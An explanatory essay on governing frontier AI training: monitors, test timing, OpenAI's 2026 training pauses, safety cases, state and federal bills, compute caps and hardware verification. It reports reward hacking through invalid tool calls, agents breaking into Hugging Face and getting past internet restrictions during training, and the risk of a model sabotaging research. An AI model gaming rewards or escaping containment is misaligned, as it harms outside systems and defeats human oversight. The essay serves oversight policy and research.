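In reinforcement learning, developers watch the average score on the training tasks. If the score rises, the model may be getting better at the tasks, or it may have found a way to raise its score without getting better at them, as Cursor's model did with its invalid tool calls. Developers can tell which only by looking at records of what the model did. These records are also some of the best evidence of how the model behaves when it has tools and a goal, but a large run produces far more of them than people can read.

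OpenAI's statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes automated detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated reviewers. The company requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

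A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning. OpenAI therefore also evaluates during training how easy a model is to monitor, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

### Why an early checkpoint can understate the finished model

Some abilities develop quickly, so an early checkpoint may lack abilities that the final model has. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, gives the example of in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt), which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. In a 90-day run at a steady speed, the total compute used grows fivefold between day 18 and day 90.

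The last part of pre-training can also improve a model more than expected from its share of the compute. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which noticeably reduces the loss, and they often add their best data during mid-training.

Post-training makes a bigger difference. A base model may fail a test because it continues the question instead of answering it. It also lacks the skills that reinforcement learning will add. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from under 20% to 71%, so a test of the base model would have greatly understated what the trained model could do. Tools and longer reasoning widen this gap.

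Testers can partly correct for this by fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint before they test it. Under its first safety framework, from 2023, OpenAI planned to fine-tune models for dangerous abilities and then test them with and without safety measures, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. But a quick round of fine-tuning can't reproduce months of reinforcement learning. Finding a dangerous ability in an early checkpoint is strong evidence about the finished model, but finding none is much weaker evidence, and it gets weaker as training continues.

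### When to test

OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at least every time "effective" training compute doubled. Effective compute counts improvements in methods as if they were extra computation. Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a fourfold increase between tests. If an ability develops over a fivefold increase in compute, testing at every doubling guarantees at least two tests during that increase, while testing at every fourfold increase guarantees only one. The commentary on OpenAI's framework preferred the shorter interval for a similar reason.

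Using training compute to trigger tests works better for pre-training than for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o on difficult science questions with perhaps 10% more training compute, so a test due at the next doubling would have come too late to catch the improvement. Effective compute is meant to solve this problem, but a developer can only tell how much of it reinforcement learning has added by measuring how much the model has improved, which was the purpose of the test.

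A time trigger, such as a test every week, avoids that circularity. It also works for models like Cursor's Composer, whose training has no planned end. But the right interval depends on the cluster's size. In one week, 100,000 modern chips can perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the whole Llama 3.1 405B run used, whereas DeepSeek's 2,048 chips performed about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in a week of training V3.

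The third option is to test at the boundary between stages, for example after pre-training or before staff start using the model. At that point the developer has a finished checkpoint and a decision to make, and an auditor can easily check whether the test took place. But a stage can last for months, and developers don't agree on where some stages begin.

Companies mostly combine these triggers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they typically provide for tests during training, before deployment and afterwards, and set conditions for halting development. Under the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, signatories run lighter tests between full risk assessments. They define and justify their own trigger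 points for these tests, which can depend on time, compute, the stage of development or wider access to the model. This flexibility makes sense while methods are changing so fast, but it also lets a company choose long intervals between tests.

A reasonable schedule would include automated tests each time compute doubles during pre-training and at least weekly tests during reinforcement learning. Full tests, with fine-tuning, would come before anyone gives the model wider access. Monitoring is still necessary because a model that acts with real tools can do harm between tests.

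### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The company had already restricted some research after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

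On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the model's behaviour. Many other Astra workloads had to wait until they met a stricter security standard, and OpenAI gave safety research priority. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from 2023.

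The pause applied only to OpenAI and covered only some of its training. The company did not announce a halt to pre-training. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). It did not resume until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI added that it expected to pause again as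 AI develops. Condon's report places the decision on about 25 September, but OpenAI later dated the pause from the 20th, so outsiders evidently couldn't tell when the training had stopped.

OpenAI's monitors detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the company took about two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞. If this was a top-priority alert, staff took far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August.

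### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published guidelines that call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case, but it calls this goal an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

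*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument about deploying a particular system. A safety case for training is harder to write, because it concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. A simple one might claim that the latest checkpoint has shown no serious misbehaviour, that the next month of training is unlikely to change this, and that staff would notice and stop the model if it did. Test results can support the first claim, and drills can support the third. The second is a forecast, and developers are not good at forecasting which abilities will appear.

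*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, reports that under the guidelines, someone from a different team also looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. The documents then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case and for any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. The company must keep tamper-proof records of what agents do during reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use. It must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. After a serious incident, it should publish its findings and tell any affected outsiders as soon as possible. OpenAI was still implementing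 these rules when it published them.

One rule pauses a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. It might not have helped on 20 September, because someone looked at the alert within minutes and the delay came afterwards.

Individual vetoes are a stronger check than a majority vote, since one worried executive can stop a run. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and so does the author of the dissenting report. Auditors should get enough access to verify the argument, but the veto stays with the company's leaders. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left and argued in an essay on 3 October that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough". He blames the company's culture of sprinting from one launch to the next more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*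 (2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, written procedures will help only when reviewers are willing to delay a launch.

In November, OpenAI said that a model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can stop training or withhold the model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions.

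OpenAI also introduced a central system for stopping models during research. *Control Room* explains that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. This also stops a reinforcement-learning run, which can't continue without output to learn from. Ordinary pre-training doesn't depend on the model's own output, so it would need a different way to be stopped.

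The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so a faster switch would not shorten the time it takes to decide. OpenAI has removed that delay for at least one kind of alert. The system now stops the job automatically if the monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet.

### Use inside the company

Staff often start using a model well before the public can, so a check done only at public release comes after internal use has begun. At OpenAI, a model in internal deployment can access the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk, because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

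Lehane (2026) reports in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that since September, OpenAI has required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before broader internal use. In July, OpenAI had to withdraw access to another model after limited staff use revealed failures that such tests had missed. Giving a model to a small group first and recording what it does is therefore a useful check too, provided that someone can withdraw access quickly.

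The model may also help build its successor. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds it sensible to require an evaluation before a model does this work, but asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a model can do internal research. Ordinary customers don't connect a model to a laboratory's training systems, so their experience may be a poor guide to how dangerous it would be to do so. The rule would also expose the public to a model to find out whether it is safe for the company to use.

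California's SB 53 already partly covers internal use. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It doesn't need permission to start using a model, and the state doesn't test the model first. These duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

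OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties in California and the EU. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" models that it uses internally. For internal models, it covers only the risk that they circumvent oversight, and not other dangers, such as an employee misusing a model that has not been through safety training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* may cover some of these dangers, but the company can change that document when it likes.

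### The EU's research exemption

It is unclear how far the EU's AI Act applies to a model before its release. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market or in service. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers this testing. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

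The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. When an agent in a test breaks into another company's live systems, the test has in effect moved into the real world, which supports the Commission. The companies could reply that by real-world testing lawmakers meant only planned trials, and that these tests were supposed to stay in the laboratory.

The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, which can happen months before release, so lawmakers can't have meant to ignore development entirely. But a duty to give notice is much narrower than a duty to test safely.

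OpenAI began to treat the Hugging Face breach as a security incident on 5 July, four days before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. On a strict reading, the exemption might therefore cover the tests of that model as well as those of the unreleased one.

The exemption seems strongest for a contained test of a model that the company never releases. It seems much weaker once the model has acted on outside systems or staff use it for ordinary business. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how the current law applies, and that could take years. Lawmakers could resolve the question sooner by stating which duties begin with training and which begin with internal use.

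### Proposals for outside checks

In recommendations of 18 November, the Governor of California proposes that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations also include a power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

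Two new state laws would help supply the testers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The recommendations are not law, though AB 1 would put some of them into effect.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, relies on auditors that companies hire themselves. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what the auditors should check.

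*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

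The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would involve the government most directly in development by placing its evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

| Stage | OpenAI's own rules | SB 53 duties for large developers | Proposed outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
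| Training | Safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement-learning run continues | Explain how they secure unreleased weights | Independent tests (California's recommendations); government evaluators in the company (SAFE AI Act) |
| Internal use | Review of the model and its safeguards | Assess the risks and send summaries to the state | The same, plus a risk assessment before use (AB 1) |
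| Release | A further review, with more tests | Publish a summary of the risk assessment | Federal approval (MONITOR Act) |

The MONITOR Act's approval step would give the government the clearest decision to make, but it would come latest. A company that never asked for approval could keep using the model internally, unless the regulator used its other powers. Evaluators inside the company could notice a problem during training, but that isn't enough unless they can report it to someone who can order a stop. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators and California's emergency power would complement each other well.

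### Cost, secrecy and expertise

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. The increase for a whole training run is smaller. If a developer trains on every attempt in reinforcement learning, generating the attempts takes about a quarter of the operations, so monitoring adds about 5% to the total. If the developer trains on only one attempt in four, monitoring adds about 11%. The increase in chip time may be larger, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text.

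Delays can be more expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 H100s idle for the 11 days of the September pause would cost about $53 million. A half-hour halt for a false alarm would cost $100,000, plus a little work lost since the last checkpoint. A developer that spends billions on research every six months can easily afford short halts and an occasional long one. It may worry more about losing ground to competitors, which is a reason to apply the same rules to all developers.

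Smaller companies would find these costs harder to bear. Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, wants federal safety requirements to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that build the most capable models. OpenAI has an interest in rules that suit companies of its size, but this proposal would exempt its smaller rivals.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Useful evidence about a run includes the developer's methods, which could help competitors if they leaked. A public account of an incident can also show attackers what to try. Lorica accepts that how much to publish is a real question, but still favours giving independent evaluators access to internal models and safety procedures. Anthropic has already given researchers from METR access similar to an employee's. An evaluator can see the details under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the conclusion, as financial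 auditors do. The public then has to trust the evaluator, so it matters who chooses and pays them.

Lorica points out that government agencies will struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models, because the companies they would oversee want the same people. Governments could rely on private testing firms, but those firms could have the same conflict of interest as credit rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities got top ratings. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that has long used independent standards to test how products fail.

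The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's policy blueprint, suggests that the government could run the assessments itself. It argues that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could do this faster and more independently than a private industry that would have to start from nothing. Twenty evaluators at each laboratory would make a staff of 100, which seems achievable if the government pays well enough. A law that applied to every developer above 10^25 FLOP would cover more companies, so this approach works only if the strictest checks stay limited to a few large developers.

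Safety cases could reduce the work further. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using them to assess whether companies comply with future rules. The developer would have to assemble the evidence and explain why it is sufficient, and a small team of officials could concentrate on the weakest steps in the argument. The officials would still need access to the underlying logs and checkpoints, because a company can leave unfavourable results out of its safety case.

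## Limits on training and how compliance could be checked

A developer subject to tests, safety documentation and outside evaluation can still train as large a model as it likes unless somebody finds a problem. Other proposals would slow development without waiting for a problem, by limiting the size of a training run, the share of a company's compute that may go to research, or how soon a company may use a new model to do AI research. Supporters call these limits "pacing", but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that the word has no agreed meaning. He expects policymakers to turn to a flawed version later if nobody works out the details now.

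### A ceiling on the size of a run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposed treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI is a research institute that wants no one to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition, and each could gather its own evidence about the other's compliance.

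This ceiling is very low. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, used more than three times as much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce dangerous abilities, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. The treaty would let people keep using existing models and would exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

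Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation they would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a group with an unmonitored cluster of that size couldn't realistically break the ban, but it could pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. The chip limit therefore makes the upper threshold much harder to break than the lower one.

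A ceiling on compute also gets weaker as algorithms improve. After five years of threefold annual progress, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP does today. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods too. Scher and colleagues admit that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative. Steady progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and they don't want anyone to monitor those. A single invention can also cause a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, or about two years of normal progress.

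Research is harder to check than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest someone had done forbidden research.

The halt could last for decades, and the coalition could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this doesn't exist yet, so they also describe a gradual path that starts with transparency between countries. They argue for acting early mainly because a limit on training works only while no dangerous model exists. Once someone has trained one, governments also have to control how people run it, which is much more intrusive.

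### A cap on research compute

A government could also limit how much of a company's compute goes toward making models more capable, rather than limiting the size of each run. Final runs account for a minority of research compute, so this would cover a lot of work that a limit on run size would miss.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which sets out several options for the United States. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. A longer-lasting version would require them to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, so auditors wouldn't have to judge whether it was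 really about safety. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

A later proposal from the same group, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), gives an invented company as an example:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
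|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the cap, so the company's total falls from 66% to 20%. But a cap on the share lets research grow whenever the company buys more chips. OpenAI's computing power grew roughly fourfold a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. At that rate, a cut from 66% to 20% takes a company back to the research compute it had about ten months earlier, and a cut to 15% takes it back about 13 months. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They don't expect the delay to be enough to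 prevent a disaster, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) questions whether research is the right place to cut. Gan models a company that can take extra compute for safety from either customers or capability research. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking compute from customers early lowers the risk to 51% in the model. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. This result counts against the August proposal, which would give customers more compute, but it depends heavily on how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured.

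IFP, an American think tank, proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Only companies that passed a threshold would face incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. This avoids giving up useful progress unnecessarily, but somebody has to measure reliably whether a company has passed a threshold and act quickly if it has.

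### A waiting period

Another option in the August proposals would let a company use a model for AI research only after a waiting period, perhaps nine months from the end of training. The company could still sell its newest model, so the public would often get a model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research, the reverse of the usual order. The waiting period would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.

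The effect depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Having to use a nine-month-old model is a serious handicap if models do most of the work and improve quickly, but only a minor one if they contribute little. Lifland and colleagues hope this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will soon transform research, since those people should expect it to have little effect on them.

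In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), two members of the group judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. A cap slows a company immediately, whereas a waiting period has most of its effect later, when models do more of the research. The two members would ideally use both measures, but would push for whichever was clearly more politically feasible.

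The group's preferred system for the long run would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible disaster, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1% a month. Three companies at that level would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months, so the limit is extremely permissive by the standards of other industries. Lifland and colleagues chose this limit because they expect full-speed development to be worse. The system would let companies with better safeguards move faster, but it would depend on the assessors' judgement, and companies would have a strong incentive to pressure them.

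### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would cap research compute and impose a waiting period. Both measures would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage for the cap or the length of the wait, so how much it would slow developers is unknown.

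During the waiting period, a developer could train the model further, evaluate it, offer it to customers and use it for safety and security, but not to automate frontier AI research. The period restarts whenever the parameters change, so it would never end for a model that the developer updates every day, although the developer could keep an unchanged copy for its researchers.

The bill would also let California's Office of Emergency Services slow progress in other ways or set a minimum for safety compute from July 2027. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models and how they divide their compute, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White). Becker argues that competition between companies "is fueling nonstop acceleration that is eclipsing safety checks".

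Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, writes that he would not have endorsed something like it a year earlier because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now considers that risk worth taking. He also reports that some OpenAI employees support the bill, while the commentator known as Roon has doubts about a cap set as a share of a company's compute. One problem with such a cap is that it favours larger companies, because a company with twice as many chips is allowed to do twice as much research.

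Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, think it could gain a year if all goes very well. They list several weaknesses. Independent verification of the compute reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit until then. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day or an unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Anthropic spends roughly $100 million a day on compute, so the deterrent depends almost entirely on that unspecified percentage. They also worry about timing, because one member of their group thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will outperform human AI researchers by May 2027, and the others expect this later in 2027.

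Other lawmakers want to go further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, introduced the same day, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Congress could block all of these bills. Newsweek reports that a draft federal law, which nobody has formally introduced, would override state rules on model development for three years.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

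Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips needs reliable accounts of how a company uses its compute. A cap on research compute obviously needs them. So does a waiting period, because someone must confirm that no internal job uses a model that is too new, and so does a ceiling on run size, because someone must confirm that no cluster is doing an unapproved run. In each case an auditor must check that the chips it can see are doing what the company says and that there are no other chips.

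Accounts are also useful if a government only wants to delay large runs. Lifland warns that researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay. The next run could then benefit from all of them at once and bring a sudden jump in capability.

The website version of the reallocation proposal, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), explains how the accounts could work. A company would first log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the person or customer responsible. For a research job, it would also record the code, the data and any further jobs or AI agents the job started. For a customer's request, it would record which model answered and whether the exchange would be used in training.

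The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. This cautious definition makes it harder to pass off capability research as safety research, but it puts some useful safety research under the cap. Dean and Larsen admit that many cases are borderline, but they think the exact line matters less than making sure that no work outside the cap brings large gains in capability.

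Next, the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, the conversion rates between chips, and an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as something other than capability research, so outsiders could judge whether it had classified them honestly. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, and later moving the figures into financial reports, where false statements carry greater liability. Finally, an independent auditor would check the disclosure against the logs.

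Dean and Larsen argue that a stronger audit could keep the error to about 6% even if a company had strong reasons to mislead the auditor. If this means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%. That would still be a large cut from 66%, so an auditor could confirm that the company had slowed its research substantially, but couldn't enforce the treaty's ceiling. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, or about 180 times the largest run the treaty would allow.

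### Snapshots from the chips

To enforce a ceiling, an inspector needs evidence about individual runs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that gets this evidence from the chips themselves. During training, each chip holds part of the model's parameters in its memory. These numbers result from everything that has happened in the run so far, so they can serve as a fingerprint of it. The system works in five steps:

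1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's built-in software pauses the chip and copies the parameters in its memory. The timing is random so that the owner can't swap in other numbers beforehand.
2. The software computes a hash, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the parameters. It stores the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. The parameters stay with the developer.
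3. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data, the settings and regular checkpoints.
4. An inspector picks chips at random, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer has to supply the matching parameters and the transcript that produced them. The inspector has parts of the run recomputed, from one checkpoint towards the next, to see whether the transcript really leads to those parameters.

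A genuine transcript shows how much compute the run used, what data went into it and how much of it was reinforcement learning, so inspectors could use the same system to check many rules. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, but recomputing 1% of the Llama 3.1 405B run would cost about $600,000 in chip time.

The inspector doesn't have to visit every chip. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses some of them for a run of about 10^25 FLOP that takes 30 days. Even at full speed, it needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. Each of these has a 95% chance of having saved at least one snapshot in that time, so a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run with a probability of about 3.6%. If the inspector checks n chips, the chance of finding at least one with evidence is

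1 − (1 − 0.036)^n

This reaches 90% at about 63 chips a month. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give the same 90% chance for runs of other sizes:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are easier to catch because they leave traces on more chips. Strictly, these numbers apply to runs at least twice the legal limit. A snapshot from before a run passed the limit does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped in time. An inspector can correct for this by setting the detection threshold at half the limit.

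The last column is the relevant one for a treaty, since governments or companies might pool their chips for a secret run. By the same formula, enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP across 10 million H100s would take about 760,000 inspections a year. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 a year, so about 760 inspectors would be enough. That number is large but not absurd, given that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 in 2021. At 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would have to check every chip more than seven times a year, so random inspections couldn't enforce the treaty's lower threshold. Scher and colleagues would instead start with inspectors permanently at the monitored sites.

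The system doesn't exist yet. No one has shown how to check a transcript both efficiently and securely, and two runs with the same data and settings don't give exactly the same numbers, so an inspector has to accept small differences. The chips can also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no simple way for the software to distinguish training from other jobs. Until someone finds one, the system would have to let the owner keep some chips unmonitored. Many older chips also can't run the software.

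### What today's hardware can do

In the April 2026 review of 20 hardware mechanisms, Ansari sorted them by how close they are to practical use. Some examples:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections of data centres |
| Needs engineering | Location checks by signal delay, a register of all advanced chips |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant operation counters, proof of training like Shavit's, licences that switch a chip off when they expire |
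| Speculative | Runs that can't start until several governments approve them cryptographically |

Today's tools for checking compliance work best when the owner of the hardware cooperates. Software that looks at power, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work. Ansari concludes that an international treaty would need mostly the tools that are furthest from ready. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief, is more optimistic and describes the amount and allocation of compute as verifiable today or in the near future. Inspectors can already count chips, but proving what the chips are computing is much harder.

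An operation counter would help most in enforcing a ceiling on the size of a training run. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could alter them. A stronger design adds a separate processor, in a sealed case, to monitor everything that goes into and out of the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If chipmakers began now, the mechanisms would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. That would be far too late if AI research is automated in 2027, as some people expect.

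Ansari recommends that the sealed case meet the IAEA's standard, under which tampering can be possible but must leave evidence. A government laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive, and an inspector could see the damage. A more serious threat is a hidden flaw that someone inserts during design or manufacturing, because every chip would then have it.

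A cruder option that works with existing chips is to slow the links between servers. Training needs fast links, while a model that answers customers mainly has to send out text. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, with ones that carry 100 megabytes per second. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, sending the gradients once would then take more than two hours instead of two seconds. Inspectors could check cables far more easily than software. But researchers are developing training methods that need much less communication, and start-ups have already used them to pre-train models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents. Slower cables would also limit reinforcement learning less, since much of it consists of generating text.

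For now, a treaty to stop training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites to check compliance, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026). With better verification tools, the data centres could reopen for permitted work. Research on verification is therefore valuable even to people who oppose a halt, because it would make a halt less disruptive if governments ever decided on one.

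### Models below the line

SB 27's cap and waiting period cover only models above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues call this one of their two main concerns about the bill. They think a new model below that threshold is probably already better than the larger models available after a wait of several months, so companies could use small new models for their research and lose little. The $1 billion condition has the same weakness, because it counts only spending on models above the threshold. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

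Dean and Larsen's scheme avoids the problem because it counts all the compute a company uses for capability research, whatever the size of the model. Such a cap also slows the search for better algorithms, since researchers need compute for their experiments. But it applies only to named companies. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results might reach the developer.

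### Counting work on different chips

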